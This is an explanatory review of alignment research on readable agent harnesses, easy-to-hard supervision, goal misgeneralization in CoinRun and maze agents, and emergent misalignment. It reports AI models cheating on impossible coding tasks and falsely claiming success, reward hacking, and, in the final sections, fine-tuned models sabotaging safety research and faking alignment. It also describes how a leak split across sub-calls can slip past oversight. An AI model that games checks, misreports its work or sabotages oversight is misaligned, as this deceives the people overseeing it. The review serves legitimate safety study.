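Neither team tested oversight, so the implications for alignment are inferences. The clearest gain is that an RLM writes down how it divides the task, as text and code, while composition inside the network would leave no such record. The prompt in these experiments told the root to state its plan before acting. RLM-27B's root wrote about 3,000 tokens per task, a few pages, while the whole system processed nearly 400,000. A reviewer could read those pages, see where each piece of the work was sent, and stop the program before the next step.

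But the written record shows how the work was divided more clearly than why. Each sub-call also receives only its own part of the task. A call that drafts an e-mail may get no indication that another call has just extracted the attachment from a customer's private file, so a model trained to refuse such a leak is less likely to detect it. To catch the leak, someone would have to check the root's program as a whole.

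The same method also makes agents more capable by extending them to much longer tasks at lower cost. An agent with an unintended goal can therefore pursue it through more steps. Companies have strong reasons to build such harnesses anyway. Zhang and colleagues note that Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, already run tools and make further model calls from code. Safety researchers who work on readable harnesses probably add little to that trend, but they might influence how much of the process stays in writing.

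The results of He and colleagues also support the inference that finding each of an agent's skills safe when tested alone does not establish that the agent is safe on whole tasks. The bound above applies to forbidden acts as well as wrong answers, provided that the state at a given step is enough to tell whether an act there is forbidden. In that case, safe conduct in the tested states is little evidence of safe conduct in states that arise only in the middle of a long task. Some harms, like the leak of the customer's file, do not show up at any single step.

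A similar problem affects the evidence for safety. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, considers a plan in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next model is safe. Even if each study is sound within its stated uncertainty, the overall assessment can be badly wrong. For example, ten papers might each give some evidence that a model is not secretly pursuing its own aims. Treated as independent, they look very convincing. But if all ten rest on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a one in ten chance of being false, there is a one in ten chance that all the evidence fails together.

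Testing whole tasks is more informative than testing their parts. He et al. prove that if a mistake at the first step always ruins the task, a model's error rate on that step cannot exceed its error rate on the whole task. Good results on whole tasks are then also evidence that the model does the first step well. But there are far too many whole tasks to test each one.

### Supervising easy tasks to get good work on hard ones

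If people cannot check every hard task, they might supervise easy ones and rely on generalization for the rest. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) made an early case for this using MATH, a collection of competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5. They trained reward models to judge solutions, using human supervision only on levels 1 to 3, and then used these models on problems from all levels. The idea is close to Millidge's argument that judging generalizes further than doing.

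A 7-billion-parameter model trained by RL against such a judge solved 34.0% of a 500-problem test. The previous best RL result, from training on all levels, was 33.0%. A 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% by writing 1,024 solutions per problem and choosing the answer by a vote weighted by the judge's scores.

In the run that reached 34.0%, accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8% on the easy levels but only from 14.9% to 16.0% on the hard levels, a gain of about three problems. The better evidence for transfer is that when the judge was used to choose among many solutions, it helped more on hard problems than on easy ones. However, these models were weak by current standards, and people can eventually check answers in mathematics.

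Later results are mixed. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, using the answers of thousands of language models, and then trained models on a single level. Training helped most at neighbouring levels and less at more distant ones, where models sometimes did worse than before training. The paper argues that Sun and colleagues, among others, may have overestimated transfer, partly because human ratings of difficulty hardly match how difficult the questions are for models.

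That criticism only partly applies. Kordi and colleagues trained models to imitate correct answers, whereas the earlier claim rests mainly on reward models, which they did not test. The human rating is also arguably the relevant one for oversight, because people can supervise only what they can judge. The mismatch still matters, because problems that people find easy may be a poor sample of the difficulties a model will face later.

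*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports more favourable results. Training on simpler planning problems improved performance on more complex ones with every method tested except plain imitation of answers, and RL generalized best. But when the same procedure was described in a different form, the benefit was close to zero or even negative.

These findings are consistent if it matters how a task is made easier. The composed problems of He and colleagues and the short documents of Zhang and colleagues were small versions of the whole task, and training on them carried over to larger versions. Isolated skills were also easier, but they lacked the structure of the whole task. This suggests that people supervising models should judge small but complete tasks, such as a short investigation with its conclusion, as well as separate steps. That is also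 an inference, because these experiments measured correct answers, not honesty or obedience.

Some evidence suggests that models behave worse as tasks get harder, so a model that is honest about tasks it can complete may still lie about ones it can't. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own evaluations on coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of cases.

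Bowkis and colleagues also argue that if nobody can reliably judge the hard task, nobody can measure whether training on the easy one has carried over. Better generalization would not remove this difficulty. Splitting the hard task into checkable pieces helps only if people judge the pieces more reliably than the whole, and existing methods cannot satisfactorily combine uncertain judgements that depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues propose practising supervision on tasks that experts can check but non-experts cannot, and on research problems solved after a model's training data ends. The right answer is known in both cases, so researchers can find out whether the supervision worked.

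## The CoinRun agents: skill that carries over to the wrong goal

The experiments so far measured whether skill carries over to new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the goal also carries over. The researchers altered a few simple video games so that the intended goal and some other goal called for different actions, and gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization.

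### A coin in a new place

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earns points, and it is worth 10. A program generates the levels, so each one is a new arrangement of familiar platforms, gaps and monsters. Langosco and colleagues used RL to train agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place.

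The agents still cleared the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour in ten training runs with different random starting points. In their slides, they distinguish this from a failure of skill, which they produced in the same game by changing the picture's contrast.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment, and their standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude program that always moved right, sometimes jumping, got it almost as often (55.50%), because it often ran into the coin by accident. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's small advantage plausibly came from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, the agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping there with the coin in view behind it.

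Langosco and colleagues' test resembles a compositional one in structure, though they do not describe it that way. In training, the agent had often seen the coin and the middle of a level, but never the coin in the middle of a level. The 100,000 training levels varied in almost every other way, but the coin was never placed where "get the coin" and "go right" would lead to different behavior. The delivery robot had the same problem with the red door.

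The goal "go to the wall" would also explain the agent's behaviour, so the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall. All 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The network also contains a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to it. The critic and the part of the network that chooses actions had therefore learned different unintended goals, and someone who inspected only the critic would have wrongly expected the agent to stop at the wall.

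In another game, agents learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. More of the same training data could not determine whether the goal was the colour or the shape.

### Too many keys

The intended and unintended goals don't have to match perfectly in training. In keys and chests, the agent moves through a maze, collects keys and uses up one key for each chest it opens. Only opening a chest earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that concentrated on finding keys did well.

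The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agents routinely went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures in a corner of the screen that show the keys it already held. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agents learned to value keys partly because agents collect keys more often than they open chests, and collecting a key usually leads to opening a chest.

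### When a failure counts as a wrong goal

An agent that wastes time on keys could simply be bad at the game. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) therefore define the term by comparing what a model can do with what it does. They call a model *capable* of a task in some setting if it could learn to do the task well there much more quickly than from scratch. Its behaviour is *consistent* with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without further training.

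Let C be the set of tasks the model is capable of in the new setting, and G the set of goals with which its behaviour there is consistent. Goal misgeneralization occurs if three conditions hold:

1. The intended goal is in C.
2. The intended goal is not in G.
3. Some other goal is in G.

The first condition rules out a system that lacks the necessary skill, and the third rules out one that acts at random. Langosco and colleagues' own definition requires goal-directed behaviour and a low reward, but not the first condition. Neither definition requires the system to represent a goal internally or to want anything. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a newer formal definition that also distinguishes pursuing the wrong goal from lacking capability.

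The CoinRun agent fits the second and third conditions, since it ignores the coin and reliably reaches the right-hand end. There is also some evidence for the first. Armstrong and colleagues used their own method to get an agent to collect the coin in 71.70% of levels after 100,000 further training steps, compared with 200 million steps in the standard agent's original training.

Shah and colleagues also found examples outside these games. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of arithmetic problems with two unknowns. In each example, the model asked for the unknown values before answering. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it still asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer. It could do the sum, but its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question first.

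An agent's skill did more harm in another example, where an agent in a simulated landscape had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers substituted a bot that used a wrong order, the agent kept following it, although its input showed that it was losing points. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Doing nothing would usually have scored about zero, so the agent did worse by skilfully following the substituted bot than by standing still.

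### How a better world model can worsen the outcome

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) explains how greater skill could make such failures worse. It describes an agent that plans with a learned world model, which predicts the results of each action, and a learned reward model, which estimates how good those results would be. The agent follows the plan with the highest estimated reward. Improving the world model should reduce failures of skill, but if the reward model is systematically biased, the improvement will also make the agent better at planning towards the wrong outcome.

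The link to compositional generalization is an inference. Better compositional generalization would improve an agent's world model, since the model could handle new combinations of familiar obstacles, but it would not necessarily correct the agent's goal.

Suppose a level has two paths, one to the coin and one to the wall, and the agent can take only one. The true reward is 10 points for the coin and 0 for the wall. Because the coin and the wall were always together in training, the learned reward model assigns 10 points to the wall and only 2 to the coin. The world model correctly predicts which path leads where with probability q. The agent takes the path predicted to lead to the wall, so it reaches the coin only when the world model is wrong. Its average true reward is therefore 10 × (1 − q), compared with 10 × q for an agent with a correct reward model.

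| Accuracy of the world model (q) | Correct reward model | Biased reward model | Biased reward model, if reaching the wall costs 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 75% | 7.5 | 2.5 | −5 |
| 90% | 9 | 1 | −8 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | −10 |

The same improvement in prediction helps one agent and hurts the other. Even a small bias can do this harm. If the reward model assigned a value of 5.1 to the wall and 5 to the coin, the agent would still head for the wall whenever q was above one half.

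However, the result depends on the fork. In the real CoinRun, many coins lie on the way to the wall, so skill at clearing obstacles serves both goals. Armstrong and colleagues' trained agent collected slightly more coins than the crude program did. CoinRun therefore shows that skill can carry over without the goal, but not that more skill makes the outcome worse. That happens only when pursuing the unintended goal gets in the way of the intended one, as it did when the agent followed the wrong bot. The CoinRun agents also choose actions directly from the picture and have no separate world model to improve.

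Better prediction can sometimes correct a goal too. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that set themselves intermediate targets and estimate whether they can reach them. It argues that better estimates reduce both kinds of failure, because the agent rejects more of the problematic targets. But this would probably not help the CoinRun agent avoid choosing the wall, because it can reach the wall.

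### Training on levels that separate the goals

The simplest remedy is to include some training levels in which the two goals conflict. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, goal misgeneralization fell sharply, and larger shares reduced it further. Smaller changes in position helped less. In a maze game where a mouse learned to find cheese in the top right corner, the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, but the mouse still relied on location until the region was quite large.

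*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) measured how many such levels ordinary training needs. It used a version of keys and chests and two other maze games, one with the cheese usually in a corner and one with it usually on a dish. In keys and chests and the corner game, agents kept pursuing the unintended goal until about 10% of training levels separated it from the intended one. In the dish game, about 1% was enough.

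Ordinary training maximizes the average score, so rare levels have little influence. Suppose training can end with any agent whose average is within 1% of the best possible. If only 0.5% of levels have the cheese away from the corner, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.5%, so training can end with that agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if the share of levels that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the tolerance ε, an agent can be within ε of the best training score and still pursue the unintended goal in use.

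They propose training against regret instead. An agent's regret in a level is the shortfall from the best achievable score:

regret = best achievable score − agent's score

A second program, the adversary, looks for levels where the agent's regret is greatest, and the agent trains on those. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps presenting levels with the cheese elsewhere, even if such levels were rare at first. This is called minimax-regret training because the agent minimizes its maximum regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within ε of the optimum for this objective is also within ε of the best possible score on any mix of the game's levels.

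Real training only approximates the ideal. In the corner game, every regret-based method tested worked when 1% of levels separated the goals, while ordinary training failed. The best version worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. However, it relied on an exact calculation of the best achievable score, which is rarely possible in practice. When the same method had to estimate that score from the agent's own best attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests. The agent seldom found the few chests by chance, so the method underestimated how much better the agent could have done.

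The approach also assumes that developers can create situations that separate the two goals and reward the agent correctly in them. If both assumptions hold, compositional generalization could help alignment directly by helping the adversary combine familiar parts into the situations that training lacks. In one variant, the adversary could edit levels to separate the two goals, and this prevented goal misgeneralization even when none of the original levels separated them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect more capable AI systems to make better adversaries. Other researchers had already promoted regret-based training as a way to make agents more skilled and learn from less data, so companies may have reasons besides alignment to develop it.

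### Asking for help

An agent could also ask for help when something is unfamiliar. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun. The mentor was a second agent that had trained with the coin in random places. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose the first agent's next action.

The researchers first tried five rules that made the agent ask for help when it was unsure which action to take. All five worked better than no help, but the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin. It rarely asked when it reached the coin in the middle of the level, presumably because it was still confident about moving right.

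They then tried Deep SVDD, a novelty detector that learns what ordinary training input looks like and flags anything far from it. It worked better on the agent's internal representation of the picture than on the picture itself. But asking the mentor for help at random moments did about as well as the better version and clearly beat the five uncertainty rules. Random requests probably helped because they often came early, while the mentor could still steer the agent to the coin.

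To see how much better a rule could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two more rules on the test levels, which would not normally be possible. The rule that used the image triggered a request for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was in view and never when it was not. The rule that used only the agent's internal representation triggered requests more often when the coin was absent, mainly near ledges. This suggests the agent did not represent the coin at all. If so, a readout like the one Redhardt and colleagues used could not have found the coin, and a monitor that relied on the agent's internal state would have missed the change.

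A broader comparison, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), also favoured simple methods. It tested 23 methods in 19 environments. Simple rules based on the agent's confidence clearly beat the novelty detector in ten environments, and asking for help at random, at a well-chosen rate, beat more sophisticated methods in several. No method came first in more than three. Many of these tests used harder or unfamiliar versions of a task, which may make an unskilled agent hesitate, so they are weaker evidence about an agent that confidently pursues the wrong goal.

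Armstrong and colleagues' method needs much less help. Their agent explored 50 new levels without receiving any reward and produced two hypotheses about what had earned the reward in training, the coin or the right-hand end of the level. A person then chose between them by looking at one picture for each. After the short retraining, this agent reached the 71.70% mentioned above. A version that pursued both hypotheses at once, without a person choosing between them, collected the coin in 65.42% of levels. The method is proprietary to their company, Aligned AI, so the result is hard for others to check.

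### How much the evidence supports

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (Hadshar, 2023) calls the evidence for goal misgeneralization speculative. All the examples it found were demonstrations, some with obvious differences between training and test, and none had caused harm in real use. Because the researchers could observe only behaviour, they could not prove which goal a system had learned, or whether it had learned one at all.

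Later work answers parts of this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed that agents can learn the wrong goal even when some training levels distinguish it from the right one. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains agents as decision trees, which people can read as a series of yes-or-no tests. In a small grid game where the goal square was always in the same corner, reading the tree showed that the agent had not learned to look for the goal. This method examines the agent's decision rules as well as its behaviour, but such trees are far simpler than the networks in commercial models. The later experiments also use small games, so they do not answer the objection about harm in real use.

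Hadshar also argues that a wrong goal is often hard to distinguish from a lack of skill. Doctors tend to photograph suspicious tumours beside a ruler, and a system trained on such pictures may learn that a ruler means cancer. On more varied pictures, it will simply be bad at diagnosis. In principle, Shah and colleagues' first condition lets us test for the difference by checking whether a little retraining produces the intended behaviour. But there is no agreed threshold for "a little", and Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional.

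Hadshar's most reassuring point is that if a wrong goal usually brings visible incompetence, developers will notice and are unlikely to release the system. Better compositional generalization could weaken this point, because a more skilled system would make fewer of the mistakes that reveal a problem. Its unintended goal might show only in combinations that the developers never tested.

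## Agents trained on coloured shapes: predicting the goal in new combinations

Developers cannot test an agent in every combination, so they would like to predict what it will pursue in the untested ones. In the CoinRun experiments, researchers found an unintended goal only after they had built a test for it. Later experiments used coloured shapes in mazes to test whether researchers could predict an agent's choices from its training alone.

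### A preference that depended on chance

Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a yellow line in a maze. When tested, the agents chose a yellow gem over a red line, suggesting that colour influenced them more than shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated why by training over 1,000 agents and testing them in more than 10 million episodes.

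Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a weakness in the original test. The agent sees a shrunken copy of the maze, and the shrinking erased the line about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. They therefore built a smaller maze in which both objects stayed visible. They trained 100 agents by the same procedure, varying only the random seed, which determined each network's starting weights and training mazes. Most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred the line when it was green.

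The way computers store colour probably explains this. The agent receives the picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow appears in both the red and green grids. An agent can find a yellow line using either grid, and nothing in the training favours one over the other. An agent that relies on the red grid will tend to miss a green line and go to the gem, while one that relies on the green grid can see both. With a plain black background, an agent's choice between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line, so something else must explain the rest.

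A few agents were very unusual. Of 512 agents that learned to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, and it navigated as skilfully as the others. A developer who trained only a handful of agents would probably never have seen this preference. Any forecast based only on the training procedure will miss such cases, because all 512 agents were trained the same way.

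### 298 agents and 276 pairs of objects

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, varied the training goals instead of the seed. Their agents moved through small random mazes and earned a reward for reaching an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. They trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations of three colours and four shapes, then trained copies of these agents on a second goal, which produced 96 more. The first analysis covers these 108 agents. They trained another 190 agents with a second object that earned no reward in some of the mazes, for a total of 298.

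In the tests, each agent faced two objects at once. The researchers added a fourth colour and two more shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

Some of these tests are strictly compositional. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross has seen both colours and both shapes, but never a red diamond or a blue cross. Other tests include a colour or shape that was new to the agent. The accuracy figures below cover both kinds of test.

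Brown and Young first tested whether each agent's choices fit a single ranking of the objects. The choices could easily have been inconsistent, with an agent preferring crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses. Most of the agents had pursued one object at a time, so their training did not require consistent preferences between objects. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent using the Elo system, which is used to rank chess players. The difference between two objects' scores determines the chance of choosing one over the other. They fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict its preferences in the rest. Excluding near-ties, these predictions were correct 89.73% of the time.

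A consistent ranking of the 24 objects doesn't show that colour and shape affect their scores, because the order could be arbitrary. Evidence that they do comes from averaging the scores of all objects that share a colour or shape, which showed three patterns.

Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had found that colour explained most of their agents' choices, so neither result is a general rule. Brown and Young attribute their result to the type of image-processing network they used.

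Values from the first stage also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature brought any reward in the second stage. Agents trained on more distinct features also pursued more kinds of object.

Finally, when two successive goals shared a feature, the agent learned the second goal's new feature less well. When an agent trained on a red diamond moved on to a red cross, its preference for red grew, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Reversing the order of two such goals could change the final preferences considerably, but order had no strong effect when the goals had nothing in common.

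### Latent policy gradients

To predict these preferences from an agent's training, Brown and Young devised a method called latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's network, which has 4.8 million parameters, with ten hidden ("latent") numbers. These numbers determine a value for each colour and shape, and the value of an object is the sum of two of them:

v(object) = v(colour) + v(shape)

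If the agent can choose between objects A and B, the predicted chance that it reaches A is:

P(A) = e^v(A) / (e^v(A) + e^v(B) + 1)

The 1 stands for reaching neither object. The ratio between the chances of A and B depends only on the difference between their values.

The method then simulates training. It adjusts the hidden numbers step by step in whatever direction makes the simulated agent reach its training goal more often, until the goal object's value settles at a fixed level. In Brown and Young's fitted model this level is 1.43, at which an agent with only that object in its maze would reach it about 81% of the time. If training included no worthless object, the result of a stage reduces to a simple rule for each feature:

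new value = old value + share × (1.43 − old value of the goal object)

The share is largest for the goal's own features, and larger for features that the network picks up easily. When the goal is a red cross, the share is 0.67 for the cross shape and 0.33 for red. Other features can have small positive or negative shares, because training on one feature can change how much the agent values another.

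The rule explains why an agent learns less about a new feature when it appears with one the agent has already learned to value. Before any training, the fitted model gives red a value of −1.11 and the cross shape −0.27, so the red cross starts at −1.38 and has to rise by about 2.8. The cross shape receives two thirds of that rise and ends at 1.63. If the agent has already trained on a red diamond, red has a value of 0.67 and the red cross starts at −0.04. The red cross then has to rise by only about 1.5, so the cross shape gains much less. Psychologists have found the same effect in animals. An animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone played with it.

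The table uses Brown and Young's fitted numbers to predict how two agents whose last training goal was the same red cross would choose between a blue cross and a red ring. The choices themselves were not measured. Some sums differ by 0.01 because of rounding.

| | Trained on a red cross only | Trained on a red diamond, then a red cross |
|---|---|---|
| Value of red | −0.19 | 1.15 |
| Value of cross | 1.63 | 0.28 |
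| Value of blue | −1.05 | −1.07 |
| Value of ring | −1.15 | −1.31 |
| Value of blue cross | 0.57 | −0.79 |
| Value of red ring | −1.34 | −0.16 |
| Chance of reaching the blue cross | 58% | 20% |
| Chance of reaching the red ring | 9% | 37% |
| Chance of reaching neither | 33% | 43% |

Both agents assign the red cross the same value, 1.43, so a test on that last training goal could not distinguish them, but their predicted choices between the new objects are opposite.

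### How accurate the forecasts are

Across all 298 agents, the method identified the preferred object in 87.71% of the clear cases. The figure was 79.03% when the researchers excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object. The researchers had fitted the method's 57 settings to these same agents, but it did almost as well on agents left out of the fitting. Its error on Brown and Young's measure was 0.151 for all the agents and 0.153 for the held-out ones, where zero is perfect and guessing gives 0.368.

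These forecasts are harder to make than the ranking that reached 89.73%, because the ranking requires testing an agent on many pairs before predicting its choices on others, while latent policy gradients need only the list of goals the agent trained on, once the settings have been fitted to other agents. With settings fitted only to agents trained on one goal, the method also predicted the choices of agents trained on two, with an error of 0.185.

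A version of the method that considered only the last training goal was right in 77.28% of clear cases. A version that considered both goals but ignored their order was right in 87.10%, almost as many as the full method. An agent's earlier history therefore improves the forecast. The order of the goals can make a large difference in particular cases, as in the table, but it explains little of the variation overall.

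An object's value to an agent is only approximately the sum of its colour and shape values. Even with the best possible colour and shape values, chosen separately for each agent, the error would still be 0.125. Giving every object its own value instead would lower the error to 0.092. Part of that improvement comes from having more numbers to adjust, but part probably comes from objects that are worth more or less to the agent than their colour and shape values combined.

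The experiments also used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. Each agent had a single random seed. Brown and Young argue that the many similar combinations of goals partly make up for this. That is reasonable for average patterns, but the similar combinations would not help predict an agent like the one in 512 that preferred the white gem.

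### When the whole is not the sum of its parts

Simple learning systems may have a general tendency to add. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, studied kernel models, which approximate some neural networks. A kernel model's internal representation of its input stays fixed, and training changes only how the model weights the parts of that representation. They assume that two inputs count as similar only to the extent that they share parts. For an input with two parts, they prove that the model's output has this form:

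- for a pair seen in training: f₁(first part) + f₂(second part) + f₁₂(the pair)
- for a new pair: f₁(first part) + f₂(second part)

The model can therefore memorize any exception in its training data as a value for that pair, but it has no such value for a new pair, so it can only add up the values of the parts. With three or more parts, it can also reuse the values of smaller combinations it has seen.

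Memorizing can distort a model's answers even when addition is the right rule. In one example, a model learned to add two numbers between −4 and 4 from pairs in which at least one number was zero. It got every training pair right, but its answers to new pairs were only two thirds of the correct size, so it would give 4 for 3 + 3. The model had memorized part of each training answer as specific to that pair, and that part was missing for new pairs. Three common types of deep network, trained to add the values of pictures, also gave answers too small.

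The theorem does not cover every network. When Lippl and Stachenfeld let a small network's internal representation change substantially during training, the network worked out that A and C belong to the same group because A matches B and B matches C, a task that addition cannot solve. Brown and Young's agents also learn their own representations, so the theorem does not explain why their preferences are roughly additive, though it does suggest where to look for failures.

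The effect of taking two medicines together is not always the sum of their separate effects. *Drug–drug interactions* (Alahmari, Fatani and Ahmed, 2025) defines a drug interaction as one medicine altering the effects of another, and counts 167,065 reported cases in a database of the US medicines regulator. One possible example is pravastatin, which lowers cholesterol, taken with the antidepressant paroxetine. The combination may raise blood glucose, according to *Statins and Antidepressants* (2022).

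Suppose two medicines each improve a patient's health by 5 points when taken alone, but together lower it by 10. A model that has seen them only separately and adds their effects will predict a gain of 10 points for the pair. Training it on the pair corrects this prediction, because the model can memorize an adjustment of −20 for that combination. If the patient's age is also an input, the correction can carry over to patients of other ages, but it will not carry over to a different pair of medicines that interact for the same reason.

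Addition can handle some interactions. If two blood thinners are dangerous together, a model can give each one a risk point and raise an alarm at two points. It can learn these points from other dangerous pairs and then recognize a new pair. Lippl and Stachenfeld therefore count rules of the form "both A and B" as additive. Addition fails when combining the parts reverses their effect, as in the example with the health points.

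Memorized exceptions can also distort other judgements. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, trained kernel models on a ranking with one exception, such as A > B > C > D > E > F > G together with E > C. The models judged unseen pairs by giving each item a rank and comparing the ranks, much as Brown and Young's scores do. But the exception changed the ranks of the items around it, typically reversing the order from C to E. Whether the models still ranked the remaining items correctly depended on how they represented the pairs. Language models fine-tuned on similar rankings mostly followed the general rule but made systematic mistakes of the kind the theory predicts.

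None of these experiments tested harmful behavior, so applying them to alignment is an inference. If an agent has been rewarded separately for reading customers' files and for sending e-mails, and it values a new combination by adding the values of its parts, it may favor a plan that leaks a file by e-mail because the plan includes both actions. Penalizing that plan in training might leave other harmful combinations uncorrected, and might also make the agent avoid some harmless plans that resemble it.

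### Accurate forecasts of an unintended goal

If an agent adds the values of parts that interact, its behaviour may be harmful but still easy to forecast by adding the same values. An agent that has learned how the parts interact may behave better, but a forecast based on addition will fail. Progress in compositional generalization could therefore make agents better at recognizing harmful combinations while making simple forecasts less reliable. Forecasters would then need to account for interactions, and the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts.

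Brown and Young's results support the hope that orderly generalization makes a system more predictable. But an agent can generalize in an orderly way while pursuing an unintended goal. If the developers of the second agent in the table wanted it to find crosses, they can learn from the forecast that it will more often go to a red ring than a blue cross. They can't learn from the forecast whether this is wrong. They have to decide which goal they intended, because both "find crosses" and "find red things" fit the last stage of training.

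Once they have made that decision, they could use forecasts to compare several training plans before training anything and choose one with better predicted behaviour, such as a plan that leaves out the red diamond. Brown and Young's experiments test the forecasts but not this use of them. This would be much harder with language models, because their training has more stages and nobody has a complete list of the relevant features.

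## Good and bad conduct that spreads from one domain to others

Researchers can also train a language model to behave a certain way in one domain and check whether its behavior changes in others. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure computer code, and it started to misbehave in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

### Insecure code and bad advice

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes these examples as 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws but did not mention them. After this training, the model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers named this emergent misalignment, meaning broad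 bad conduct that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad conduct. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to open questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?" and 65% of the time when the prompts resembled the coding tasks.

Two comparison models narrowed down the cause. One was trained on secure code written for the same requests. The other was trained on the same insecure answers, but the users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security course. Neither became broadly misaligned in the standard tests. The second model is more informative because it also learned to write flawed code. Betley and colleagues suggested that an assistant must be malicious to hide flaws in someone's program, but not to supply them on request.

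Wang and colleagues found the same effect in models trained on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly. Training on good advice in the same fields did not have this effect. RL also produced emergent misalignment when the grader rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number, which contains much less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues infer that training can easily produce broad misconduct, perhaps because the model already represents it.

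The effect is also fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this depended largely on the lengths of the answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the same model.

### From cheating on tests to sabotage

Companies rarely train models to give bad advice, but RL can teach bad conduct by accident. One example is reward hacking, or scoring well on the reward without doing the intended task. A coding model might end the test program before it checks anything.

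In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking can lead to other misconduct. They gave a model documents that described reward hacks, then trained it with RL on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. Around the time the model learned to reward hack, it began to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to be aligned.

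*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that preventing the hacking, adding safety training on varied situations, and using inoculation prompting each helped. Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable in this case. The model still hacks, but hacking no longer means disobeying anyone. Dubiński and colleagues report that inoculation prompting reduced the wider misalignment by 75 to 90%. Safety training that used only chat was less reliable. It removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

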